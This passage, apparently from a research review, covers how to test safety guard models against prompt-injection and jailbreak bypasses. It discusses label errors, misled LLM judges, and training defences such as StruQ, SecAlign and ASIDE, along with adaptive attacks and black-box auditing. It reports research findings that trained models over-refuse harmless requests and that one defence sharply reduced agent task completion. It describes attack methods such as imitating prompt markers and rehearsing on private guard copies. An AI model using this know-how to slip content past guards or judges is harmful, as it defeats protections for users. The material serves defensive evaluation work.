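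If a guard accepts a written policy, the tester can avoid this by supplying the one the labellers used. Suleymanov and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard-20b a prompt based on MLCommons' categories. The guard matched 92% of the human labels made under that policy, compared with 81% of the labels across eight datasets, most of which came with labels from other sources. The material also differed, so the policy may explain only part of the gap.

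### What label errors do to a bypass rate

Suppose a guard flags 100 items labelled harmful, then clears 30 of them when an attack is applied, and 10 of the 100 are actually harmless. The reported bypass rate is 30%, but only the 90 harmful items can produce a genuine bypass. If all 10 harmless items are among the 30 cleared, the attack got 20 of 90 harmful items through, or 22%. If none are, it got 30 of 90 through, or 33%.

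In general, if B is the reported bypass rate and e is the share of flagged items that are really harmless, the bypass rate on truly harmful items lies between

(B - e) / (1 - e) and B / (1 - e)

except that it can't fall below 0 or rise above 1. Low rates suffer most. With e at 10%, a reported rate of 5% is compatible with anything from 0% to 5.6%, so the attack may not have got a single harmful item past the guard.

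The lower half of the range is often more likely, because mislabeled items tend to be borderline and a small change in score is enough to clear them. If the attack in the first example cleared 6 of the 10 harmless items, it cleared 24 of the 90 harmful ones, or 27%.

The label error rate that matters is the one among flagged items, which can be quite different from the rate for the whole test set. Suppose 20 of 100 items labelled harmful are actually harmless, and the guard flags 72 of the 80 harmful items but only 8 of the 20 harmless ones. The test set has an error rate of 20%, but the rate among flagged items, e, is 8/80, or 10%. A published audit of a dataset is therefore a poor substitute for checking the items that the guard flagged.

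### When the added text changes the request

An item that is harmful on its own can be harmless as part of a longer message. Li and colleagues tested messages that kept the original words but narrowed the overall request. GPT-6 Astra cleared far more of these messages than Jev did.

Li and colleagues asked every system, among other questions, how much harm would result if the chatbot complied with the message. They suggest that the language models judged the answer requested in the message, while Jev judged the harmful request still contained in it. Clearing the message was reasonable if the chatbot would have kept to the narrower request, but the guard should have stopped it if the chatbot would also have supplied what was originally requested. Li and colleagues did not record any chatbot answers, so nobody can say how many of the cleared messages were failures.

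Checking that the original words are still there works better for answers than for requests. If a chatbot has written out dangerous instructions, a reader can use them whatever text surrounds them. In a request, the surrounding text can change what the original words ask for, so the check alone does not show that the request is still harmful.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, added harmless text around harmful answers without altering the answers themselves. Two annotators independently labelled a random sample of 80 answers that automatic judges had flagged before the addition and cleared after it. They agreed that 75 were harmful, and a further review found harmful content in the other five. All 80 were therefore still harmful, though by the Wilson formula the true share of harmless answers among such cases could be as high as 4.6%. In two of the five disagreements,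 the added text had misled one of the annotators, so it can affect people too.

### From a cleared text to a harmful answer

An input guard can clear a harmful request without any harm following, because the main model may refuse it. If h is the share of cleared items for which the main model gives a harmful answer, then

end-to-end rate = B × h

With a bypass rate of 70% and a 20% chance of a harmful answer (h = 0.2), the end-to-end rate is 14%. Since h can't exceed 1, the bypass rate is an upper limit on the end-to-end rate for the items that the guard flagged in the clean condition. This limit holds only if the guard is the only gate and every request has to pass through it. If the application also accepts documents that the guard never reads, those documents can lead to harmful answers too.

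The 20% must be measured on the items that the guard cleared, with the added text still in place. Suppose a tester instead runs the main model on all 100 attacked items, finds 20 harmful answers, and multiplies 70% by 20% to get 14%. That result is correct only if the main model fails equally often on cleared and flagged items. The true end-to-end rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 20 harmful answers came from the 30 flagged items, to 20%, if they all came from the 70 cleared items.

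*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives a reason to expect such a link. It found that harmfulness scores taken from models' internal states tended to be lower for attacks that drew out a harmful answer than for attacks that failed. If a guard's scores followed the same pattern, the requests it cleared would be the most dangerous ones, and multiplying averages would understate the harm. However, the finding relies on automatic labels from three judges that agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.3.

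Bypassing an output guard leads more directly to a harmful result than bypassing an input guard, because the harmful answer already exists when the output guard runs. If the guard clears the answer and no other check follows, the user receives it.

Even a harmful answer may not lead to harm in the world. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labellers rated whether a model complied with a harmful request, regardless of whether its instructions would work, so malicious code that doesn't run still counts as harmful. This is a sensible way to test whether a safety measure held, but it doesn't show much about how dangerous the answer is. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own results and warns that a high score from an automatic evaluator is not evidence of actual harm.

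### Language models as labellers

Reading thousands of texts takes a lot of work, so testers often ask a language model to judge which ones are harmful. If this judge also reads the text that the attack added, the attack can mislead it as well as the guard. For example, an attack might get 64 of 100 harmful items past the guard. If the tester counts only the items that the judge calls harmful, and the added text misleads the judge on 48 of the 64, the reported bypass rate is 16% instead of 64%. An attack that always misled both models would have a reported bypass rate of 0%.

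Gao's results show that this can easily happen. He compared four automatic judges with the majority human label on each of HarmBench's 596 answers, then put four kinds of harmless text around the harmful answers that each judge had flagged. In the table, the share of answers that each judge labeled harmful is calculated from Gao's figures. The human labelers judged 45% of the answers harmful.

| Judge | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Called harmful (%) | Flagged answers cleared after an addition (%) |
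|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5 | 97.4 | 53 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0 | 64.8 | 36 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 17.4 | 8 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9 | 5.9 | 3 | 100 |

The last column counts an answer if any of the four additions cleared it, and for Qwen2.5-3B it is based on only 16 answers. The three language models were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so better prompts might have raised their recall. The HarmBench classifier, which its developers trained for this task, was much harder to mislead with ordinary text, but an attack that used the classifier's own weights got 21 of 30 harmful answers past it.

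Depending on the judge, the same 596 answers would give a success rate anywhere from 3% to 53%. Gao recommends multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision, which removes false alarms. For the HarmBench classifier this gives 44%, close to the human figure. It makes the estimate worse for a judge that misses most harmful answers, as Gao acknowledges. The full correction also divides by recall:

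true share = share flagged × precision / recall

For Qwen2.5-7B, the corrected rate is 8.4% × 0.94 / 0.174, or 45%. The correction is exact here because the precision and recall come from the same answers as the 8.4%. On new material both can change, and precision falls when harmful answers are rarer, even if the judge works as before.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges on harder material. Its researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four models, both directly and with several kinds of attack. An automatic judge flagged answers as harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of the flagged answers. They found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper gives 78%, but it swapped the percentages for the two groups.) Four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, then classified a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Their average accuracy was below 60%, when guessing would have given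 50%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for the judge's precision.

This sample leaves out the obvious refusals, because the first judge had already removed them, so the same judges would do better on a full set of answers. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models with five styles of instruction on 534 items and found much closer agreement with human labels for GPT-4o and several large open models. A single annotator supplied the labels, so there is no measure of how far people would have agreed with one another, and they did not test whether the judges resist attack. The two results are compatible because a judge can handle typical answers well and still do little better than chance on doubtful ones, and a bypass test produces many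 doubtful answers.

A blind human audit in *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that 14% of the answers flagged by one judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench classifier and 88% of those flagged by both.

Agreement between judges does not guarantee that a label is correct, however. If five judges were each right 90% of the time and made independent errors, at least four of them would be wrong together on only about one item in 2,000. But real judges' errors are correlated. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously about the answers to some requests but contradicted the human labels. When all the other judges were wrong about an answer, one judge's accuracy fell to 17%. Test sets that accept a label because several models agree on it, as *BabelSafe* does, may therefore contain errors that adding another model would not reveal.

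### Labels that do not depend on the added text

The simplest protection is to label each item before adding the attack to it. The attack can't influence a label that already exists, and the tester can reuse that label for every form of the attack. But if the added text changes the request, the label may no longer apply. Labels assigned in advance are therefore most reliable for answers, and for additions that clearly don't change the request.

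An LLM judge that is given only the original item has the same strength and the same weakness. *Omni-UBench* (2026) used this approach to relabel existing datasets with four language models. Where a dataset recorded the harmful text used to make an item, the models judged that text. For images and recordings without such a record, they judged captions and transcripts produced by other models, which may introduce new errors. A judge can still make ordinary mistakes when the added text is hidden, so the tester still needs human labels for a sample.

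In end-to-end tests, a judge can likewise read the original request and the main model's answer without the text added for the guard, as the human labellers did for *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The added text could still affect the judge if the main model repeats it in its answer.

Someone has to read the altered request to find out whether the addition changed its meaning. The reviewers should not know the guard's verdict, and at least two should label each item independently so that the tester can report how often they agree. As Gao's audit showed, the added text can mislead reviewers too. As a precaution, the tester can give the original items to one group and the altered items to another. If the second group labels fewer items harmful, the tester can examine the items on which the groups differ to see whether the addition changed the request or the reviewers missed the harm.

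Correcting the bypass rate requires reviewing both the items that the guard cleared and those it still flags. Suppose the guard flagged 100 items and cleared 30 of them under attack, and reviewers find that 24 of the 30 are harmful. There are 24 genuine bypasses, but the corrected rate also depends on how many of the 70 items still flagged are harmful. If 66 are, the rate is 24/90, or 27%. If 36 are, it is 24/60, or 40%. When there are too many items to review, the tester can review a random sample from each group and include the sampling error in the interval around the corrected rate.

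## Defences that separate content from prompt, and how they are tested

If a guard misreads content because it fails to separate that content from its own prompt, making the boundary clearer should lower the bypass rate. Each defence below changes one supposed cause of this error, so testing a model with and without the defence also shows how much that cause matters. Researchers developed almost all of these defences for assistants, which write text and carry out instructions. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of test items in which the assistant follows a request planted in its data. A guard only returns a verdict, so these results are indirect evidence about guards.

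### Content that cannot produce control tokens

A tokenizer often converts the characters of a control marker into the reserved token wherever they occur. Open-weight models have public markers and templates, so anyone who can get text into the prompt can write a genuine marker. Developers can switch off this conversion for untrusted text, or delete the marker's characters before tokenizing it. Deletion changes the content, which is a problem if, for example, a programmer wants help with a chat template. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) describes an encoding that keeps the text intact but prevents it from producing a reserved token, whatever template the model uses.

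The experiments in that paper cover five models and three methods of cleaning the text, and they treat the reserved token and the way it looks as separate causes. If imitated markers stop working once content cannot produce the token, the token was responsible; otherwise, the model is responding to text that only looks like a marker.

Text that only resembles a prompt's labels can make a model follow an injected instruction. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two undefended 7-billion-parameter models whose prompts used plain-text labels. Exact copies of the labels made the models obey a planted request at least 90% of the time, and nine altered versions worked 61% to 93% of the time. Because these labels were ordinary text, the test doesn't show how a model reacts to an imitation of a reserved token. But Llama Guard 4's section tags are also ordinary text with no reserved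 tokens, so safer encoding can't protect them.

### Reserved markers with training

StruQ, short for "structured queries", combines markers with training. Ordinary software receives the instruction and the data separately, puts reserved tokens around each, and deletes anything in the data that could produce those tokens. Chen and colleagues trained the models on a mixture of unchanged examples and examples whose data also contained an unrelated instruction, sometimes inside a fake exchange. In every example, the correct answer responded only to the real instruction.

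They tested Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on 208 items. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama with StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied prompt structure | 96 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Rewording by another language model | 97 | 9 | 100 | 36 |
| Search using the model's weights | 97 | 58 | 99 | 56 |

Zero successes in 208 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.8%. The quality of the models' ordinary answers hardly changed.

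Training accounted for most of the protection against simple attacks. With plain-text labels and no filter, the best of six such attacks worked on the untrained Llama model 41% of the time. Training on unrelated instructions alone lowered this to 16%, training on imitated exchanges alone lowered it to 3%, and the two together lowered it to 0%. With this training and the filter in place, the best attack using copied or slightly altered markers succeeded 1% of the time, whether the real markers were reserved tokens or plain text. Training evidently taught the models to distinguish instructions from data, which they had not learned to do before. The last two rows of the table show the limits of this training. The rewording attack adapted its planted requests to the task at hand, whereas the training examples had used unrelated ones.

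Explaining the boundary to the model was much less effective in the StruQ experiments. Quotation marks around the data lowered the success rate of attacks using copied structure only from 96% to 85%, and a warning in the prompt lowered it to 83%. Markers and an instruction about them removed nearly all mistakes in Panthi and colleagues' test, but that test had no attacker.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argued that StruQ's training was incomplete because it showed the model only the right response. SecAlign also shows it the wrong one, which obeys the planted request, and trains it to prefer the right one. The training minimises this loss:

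loss = -log σ( β × [ log(π(good)/π₀(good)) - log(π(bad)/π₀(bad)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives to a response, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, β is a constant, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(-t)). When training starts, π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2 (about 0.69). The loss falls as the good response gains probability relative to the bad one. With β = 0.1, as in the experiments, a bracket of 30 gives a loss of about 0.05.

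After this training, the strongest attacks succeeded 1% of the time on Mistral 7B Instruct and 8% on Llama 3 8B Instruct, compared with 27% and 45% with StruQ. Guards may not see the same improvement over StruQ. An assistant can respond in many ways, so making the right response more probable does little to rule out a particular wrong one. When a guard can only answer "yes" or "no", raising the probability of one answer already lowers the other. Chen and colleagues make the same point about classifiers in general. Showing the wrong response during training might still help gpt-oss-safeguard, which writes out its reasoning before the verdict.

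### Shortcuts that look like separation

SecAlign can severely reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama 3.3 70B and ran AgentDojo, a test set in which an agent uses software tools to complete tasks. Without any attack, the undefended model completed 59.8% of the tasks and the SecAlign version completed 6.2%. No attack succeeded against the SecAlign version, but an agent that does so little is also unlikely to carry out an attacker's instructions.

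The training data had always put the planted instruction at the end, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, that was often the user's genuine request. Moving about half of the planted instructions to the beginning of the data raised task completion from 15.5% to 84.5%, with the rest of the improved training unchanged. The rise above the undefended model's 59.8% seems peculiar to this model, since three others lost one or two percentage points.

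This improved version, Meta-SecAlign, kept the attack success rate below 10% on every test with fixed attacks. An attack search that used the model's weights still succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 98.1% on the undefended model and 53.8% with the original SecAlign.

Another of its results is more directly relevant to guards, which must process text that looks like an instruction without obeying it. When asked to paraphrase commands, the undefended Llama model did so correctly 19.8% of the time and the trained one 78.9%, so the trained model had not simply learned to skip commands.

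Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found similar shortcuts in models trained to tell system text from user text. The models relied on the type of task and on how close a passage was to the beginning of the input. Training on more varied examples helped, but tended to fix one shortcut at a time. Changing the position numbers, which tell a model where each token is in the input, made the boundary between system and user text clearer and reduced the model's reliance on these shortcuts.

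A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a guard model has learned to recognise roles. It could instead have learned that harmful content always comes in a certain place, or that the policy is always short, and then fail with a longer policy. Testers can look for such shortcuts by varying the legitimate parts of the prompt as well as the attack.

### A trained order of authority

Markers show where each part of a prompt begins, but the model also needs to know which part to follow when they conflict. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the system message above the user's messages, and both above the output of tools. For compatible instructions, they split a request into pieces, assigned the pieces to different roles, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come at once. For conflicting instructions,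 they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed.

The training raised resistance to attack by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack it had left out. A system message that only explained the ranking worked far less well. But the trained model refused harmless requests more often in two of the over-refusal tests, one made up of requests that looked like attacks and the other of innocent questions about the system message.

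Over-refusal is still a risk in more recent training. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, name it as one of the shortcuts a model can learn. Their training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the ranking from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its helpfulness on general safety tests also improved. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses Python programs to produce both the right and the wrong response to each pair of conflicting text-processing instructions, so the training labels do not depend on a language model's judgment.

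A guard is in one way an easy case for this method, because it should never follow instructions in the content. Wallace and colleagues make the same argument about tasks such as summarising, where the model should treat everything the user inserts as data. But a ranking only settles conflicts between instructions. If imitated structure leads a guard to judge the wrong text, the guard can follow the developer's policy fully and still return the wrong verdict. If such attacks still work after training on the ranking, the guard is probably misidentifying the text it should judge rather than obeying the wrong party.

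Protection also varies with the task. In the Meta-SecAlign comparison, planted requests succeeded against GPT-5 in 0.2% of AgentDojo cases but 52.6% of SEP cases, which hide stray questions in a passage of text. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 2.3% and 74.6%. Newer models have since replaced both, and developers may not have trained them to ignore SEP's questions because the questions are harmless. But a guard's work is more like processing a passage than using tools, so good results on agent tests are weak evidence that a guard is protected.

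### Separate representations for instructions and data

In the defences so far, the word "write" has the same initial embedding, or list of numbers, in the policy and in the content. *ASIDE* changes this by rotating the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. The rotation turns each pair of numbers (a, b) into (-b, a), so (3, 1) becomes (-1, 3). Each embedding keeps its length, and data tokens keep their distances from one another, so what the model has learned about their meaning remains usable. The original and rotated versions are perpendicular, since a × (-b) + b × a = 0. The method requires the software to identify which tokens are data, which is possible in a guard because the developer inserts the content into the template.

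The ASIDE paper compares its method with two others on six text-generating models, trained on ordinary instructions with no examples of attacks. One gives the models reserved markers and an explanation of them, and the other, an earlier method, adds a learned set of numbers to each data embedding. When requests were planted in ordinary text, the average attack success rate was 14.7% with markers and 4.9% with ASIDE. On another set, the rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, though the drop ranged from 39 percentage points for Qwen3 8B to almost nothing for Llama 2 7B. The earlier method brought little or no average improvement.

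Measurements inside Llama 3.1 8B suggest why. With either method, a simple classifier could perfectly separate instruction tokens from data tokens at the input. In later layers, its accuracy stayed highest with ASIDE, but fell with the earlier method to about the level of the model with markers. A label at the input seems to help only if it is still present in the model's internal states when the model computes an answer. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) therefore adds the label to the model's intermediate states as well.

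The best causal evidence comes from an experiment on 1,000 SEP items. The researchers changed only the planted question's embeddings, to the unrotated ones that mark instructions. The model then answered the question almost twice as often, so the rotation was protecting the model. But this model had learned to rely on the rotation, so the experiment doesn't show that shared embeddings cause most of the confusion in ordinary models. The model also answered some planted questions despite the rotation, which shows that a model can identify which text is data and still act on it.

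### Why filtering for structure causes false alarms

An application that instead rejected any content resembling part of a prompt would often reject ordinary text. Forms have labelled fields, code contains tags and comments, and chat logs alternate between named speakers. StruQ's filter, for example, deletes every pair of hash marks, including those that begin many headings in Markdown, a common format for notes and software documentation.

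A narrow filter misses imitations that differ slightly from the real markers, and a broader one flags more legitimate text. Suppose that out of 100,000 messages, 20 contain an attack and 2,000 are harmless but laid out like a prompt. A filter that flags all 20 attacks and a quarter of those 2,000 harmless messages raises 520 alarms, of which 96% are false.

Training a model to reject prompts with unfamiliar markers can make it less useful and easier to attack. Chen and colleagues trained Llama this way in one variant of StruQ. The model also rejected some legitimate inputs, and its score for ordinary answers fell from 67.2% to 60.3%. The best simple attack succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 41% with no defence.

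Deleting suspicious text creates a different risk for guards. If the guard checks the cleaned version but the main model receives the original, the model reads text that the guard never checked. The application has to pass on exactly the version the guard checked, so the user's document may reach the model with parts missing.

### Four measurements for a defended guard

A single bypass rate can make a bad defence look good. The table lists four faults and the measurement that reveals each one.

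| Fault in the defended guard | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|
| It recognises only the attacks used in training | Bypass rate on unseen forms |
| It misses more harmful text even without an attack | Clean recall |
| It flags anything laid out like a prompt | Over-refusal on harmless forms, code and chat logs |
| It ignores text that looks like an addition | Recall on harmful text that accompanies harmless text |

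The StruQ experiments clearly show the first fault. A simple instruction attack succeeded against BIPIA, an earlier trained defence, 5% of the time on BIPIA's own test set but 54% of the time on StruQ's. Testers therefore need to hold out whole kinds of structure from the training data, not just new wordings of a familiar attack. Even that doesn't test the defence against attackers who adapt to it. Kanwat trained Shieldstral to score content at least as high as its most harmful part. This cut the bypass rate from 75% to about 1% on held-out forms of the enumerated kinds, but an adaptive search still got 47 of 50 items past the guard.

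Clean recall matters because training can lower the bypass rate while making the guard worse at detecting harmful items when there is no attack. Suppose a guard flags 90 of 100 harmful items without an attack, and an attack gets 45 of those 90 through. After training, the guard flags only 60 without an attack, and the attack gets 6 of those through. The bypass rate falls from 50% to 10%, but the number of harmful items missed under attack falls only from 55 to 46, and the number missed without an attack rises from 10 to 40.

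Testing for over-refusal requires harmless texts with prompt-like layouts, such as forms and chat logs, because a general set of harmless prompts may contain few of them. A tester can compare how often the guard flags these texts before and after training, then test plain versions of the same texts to see whether the layout is responsible.

The fourth measurement is specific to guards. An assistant trained with StruQ or SecAlign should answer as if the planted text were not there. A guard that did the same would miss harm in the planted text, which the main model would still receive. The tester should therefore combine harmful and harmless passages in different orders, with and without imitated structure, and check that the guard flags the combined text. The harmful passages must be ones that remain harmful when combined with harmless ones.

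### Whether a trained guard's verdict is enough

The argument for relying on a trained guard is that attacks then take more effort. Training stopped nearly all the simple attacks in the StruQ and SecAlign experiments and added no computation at run time. In the StruQ tests, the rewording attack needed about 100 queries per item, and the search using the model's weights needed about 256,000. An application can slow down or ban users who make many flagged attempts. For many chatbot answers there is also no practical alternative, because permission settings cannot separate dangerous explanations of chemistry from safe ones, and people cannot read every message.

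100 queries is not many for a computer program. An attacker can rehearse on a private copy of an open-weight guard, where nobody counts the attempts, and send the application only the text that worked. A bypass rate of 1% on a fixed test set doesn't mean that 99% of real attacks will fail, because attackers look for inputs that get through. Against Meta-SecAlign, fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, but attacks found by a search that could use the model's weights succeeded 47.1% of the time.

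When an application can take actions, it is safer to let the guard's flag stop an action but never let a "safe" verdict authorise one by itself. Suppose an assistant reads an email asking it to forward the user's tax records to a stranger, and the guard mistakenly clears the email. If ordinary software lets the assistant forward files only to approved contacts, the records are still not sent. That rule checks only the recipient's address, so imitated structure in the email cannot affect it. Wallace and colleagues suggest asking the user to approve certain actions, and Chen and colleagues, in the Meta-SecAlign paper, likewise treat restrictions on actions as a complement to training.

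These controls also have drawbacks, because rules block some legitimate actions and people who see many approval requests may stop reading them. The guard's verdict may be enough for a chatbot message that the main model can still refuse. The success of adaptive attacks is a strong reason to require a separate check for payments, deletions and the release of private data. A second language model that reads the same text is a poor choice for that check because it may make the same mistake.

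## What testing a guard from outside can and cannot show

Many testers cannot look inside the guard and can only send texts to a company's service and record the verdicts. This lets them measure a bypass rate, but does not always let them explain it or predict how the guard would handle a different attack.

### What each level of access shows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access to AI systems into levels. With black-box access, an auditor chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system. The table applies these levels to a guard.

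| What the tester has | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Verdicts | How often the tested attacks change a verdict, and how often verdicts change by chance |
| Scores | How far each attack moves an item, even if the verdict stays the same, and what would happen at other thresholds |
| Weights | How the guard represents policy and content internally, and how it holds up against attacks that exploit its internal calculations |
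| Development records | Whether the training data included similar attacks, and which other filters surround the guard |

Suppose an attack lowers an item's score from 0.98 to 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard flags the item both times, so a tester who sees only verdicts records no effect. The scores show that the gap between the two logits fell from 3.9 to 0.2, so a slightly stronger attack would probably succeed.

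Missing scores also limit ordinary comparisons. When Inan and colleagues compared the first Llama Guard with other moderation tools, their main accuracy measure combined results across all thresholds. They could not calculate it for GPT-4, which gave them no probability, or for Microsoft's Azure service, which returned only a whole-number severity score from 0 to 6. For those two, they had to compare results at a single threshold.

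A guard's verdicts are weak evidence of how it reached them, because different internal causes can produce the same verdict. The control conditions described earlier can distinguish between some of these causes, such as judging the wrong text and treating imitated structure as a sign of safety, but they can rule out only explanations the tester has thought of.

Asking the guard to explain itself doesn't solve the problem. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them. Readers therefore have reason to be cautious about gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning, which looks like a direct record of its judgment. OpenAI did not directly train that reasoning to look a certain way, which removes one source of distortion, but the reasoning may still differ from how the model reached its decision.

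A tester who has the weights can examine and change the guard's internal states. Examining them shows what information is present, but not whether the guard uses it for its verdict. For example, a probe might find that the guard represents a passage as part of its policy even though the verdict depends on something else. Changing one internal feature and watching the verdict gives better evidence of cause, as in the ASIDE experiment that changed only the embeddings of a planted question. The result still applies only to one change in one model on the items tested. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading concepts from internal states are imperfect, and that thorough analysis of large models is still an open problem.

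They give an example in which internal evidence would be unusually strong. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the chatbot's internal states whether the user was conservative or liberal, the chatbot would be very unlikely to be adapting its answers in this way. This reasoning is harder to apply to guards, because a guard has to represent the content in detail to judge it. Traces of an injected instruction will therefore normally be present whether or not they affect the verdict.

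### What zero bypasses mean

If none of 100 independent attempts gets past a guard, the true bypass rate could still be about 3%. This is the one-sided 95% upper limit, the rate at which 100 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

upper limit = 1 - 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 100, the exact value is 2.95%, compared with 3.7% from the two-sided Wilson interval described earlier. A guard with a true bypass rate of 1% would have a 37% chance of recording no bypasses in the same test.

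A guard with a 1% bypass rate offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. Over 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. At a true rate of 3%, about 100 attempts give the same chance. Real attempts are rarely independent, since an item that has resisted 50 similar attacks may well resist the next 50.

The upper limit also applies only to the kinds of attack that the tester sampled. If the 100 attempts were a random sample from a public collection of attacks, the 3% limit applies to that collection. It sets no limit for kinds of attack that the collection leaves out, and an attacker is free to use those.

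Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a more extreme example in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide written mainly for research on image classifiers. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Someone who deliberately looks for weaknesses may find one much sooner. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because proving it would require showing that no attack works.

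A test sometimes finds zero bypasses only because the tester made a mistake. Carlini and colleagues write that attacks very often fail because of a correctable error in how the researcher applied them. An attack can also work as intended but be weaker than it could have been, and *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, a 2022 paper on testing such attacks, points out that this is hard to detect.

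Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a new attack on defences that researchers have already broken, and on models that the tester has broken on purpose. A tester of guards could train a small guard to misread imitated structure and check that the attack succeeds against it. If the attack fails against both this guard and the real one, its failure against the real one is uninformative. If it gets 80 of 100 items past the broken guard and none past the real one, that is at least some evidence that the real guard is more resistant, although the attack may instead suit the broken guard's template better.

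### Testing that adapts to the guard

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper on defences for image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. The attacker is limited only by the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. If the developer changes the defence, the tester has to design a new attack that takes the change into account.

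Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks of very limited use. Existing attacks were tuned against existing defences, so they may fail against a new one just because it is different. Carlini and colleagues also ask testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defence may rely on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by sending queries. A new random code that the application generates for each request can meet both conditions. A fixed template that the developer keeps private is a weaker secret, because a guard trained on it may need retraining if the template leaks.

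*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences. The researchers read each paper for reasons the defence might still fail, tested those hypotheses, and then designed attacks for that defence. They published their evaluation of every defence they had initially selected, not just their most successful attacks.

Several of the checks in the 2019 guide also apply to guards. Running many nearly identical attacks adds little. Once a search has run long enough, doubling the number of attempts should not raise its success rate. If the bypass rate rises from 10% after 50 attempts per item to 18% after 100, then 50 attempts were too few, and 18% may still underestimate the attack's success rate. An attack that can use the guard's weights should also do at least as well as one that cannot. If it does worse, the tester should suspect a problem with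 the attack before concluding that the guard is strong.

Researchers who study image classifiers usually allow only small changes to an image, so that it still shows the same thing. Text has no equally simple limit. Carlini and colleagues mention a closer parallel, malware detection, where an altered program counts as a successful attack only if it still does its damage. Similarly, a text that gets past a guard counts only if it is still harmful, so someone has to check whether the texts the search produces are harmful.

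Kanwat's trained guard and Meta-SecAlign both did far better against fixed attacks than against attacks adapted to them. In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against each one they find, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports a related proposal from Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-manager company 1Password, that every change to a model or prompt should trigger a predefined set of attacks. This would catch an update that reopens an old weakness. But the attacks don't adapt to the defense, and if developers keep fixing the failures, their system will eventually pass without necessarily being safer against other attacks.

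### Changes the tester cannot see

A provider can replace a hosted guard without changing its name. Suppose a guard flags 90 of 100 harmful items in the clean condition on Monday. On Tuesday the provider installs a more lenient version, which would flag only 80 of those 90. If the tester runs an attack on Wednesday that has no effect, the bypass rate will appear to be 10/90, or 11%. Alternating clean and attacked items avoids most of this error. Testers can also repeat a fixed set of clean items throughout the test and record the date and any version number the provider supplies.

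A relay, a service that forwards requests to models hosted elsewhere, adds uncertainty. It may send a request to a different model, add instructions or cut long texts short. It may also offer a compressed copy of an open-weight guard. Mistral publishes instructions for compressing Shieldstral and tells users to expect trade-offs between size and performance, so two services offering Shieldstral could return different scores. If the guard is open-weight, a tester can run some of the same texts on a private copy and compare the results.

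Hidden filters can make a guard look much stronger than it is. Suppose a provider puts a pattern filter in front of its guard, and a tester adds an attack to 1,000 items that the guard flags without it. The filter stops 950 of them and the guard clears 20 of the other 50. The tester sees a bypass rate of 2%, which is correct for the service as a whole. But the guard cleared 40% of the items it received, so an attack that the filter misses could succeed much more often. Casper and colleagues list the inability to study components separately among the main limits of black-box access. They also warn that a developer who knows the test cases can change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

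Some services return no probabilities, so testers ask the model to write how confident it is. The model generates this number as text instead of calculating it from the logits, as the guard's score is. A model might write "95%" for nearly every item. Added text might change the number without changing the verdict, or change the verdict without changing the number. Self-reported confidence can be worth studying, but a tester shouldn't treat it as the guard's score or use it to measure how close an attack came to succeeding.

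Software can clip even real probabilities before the tester sees them. Mistral's sample code for running Shieldstral on a server sets a floor of -10 on the log-probability of each answer, so the measured gap between "yes" and "no" cannot exceed 10. An attack that reduced the true gap from 14 to 11 would appear to have no effect. Mistral's code for running the model directly does not use this floor, so the same model and text can give different results depending on the software.

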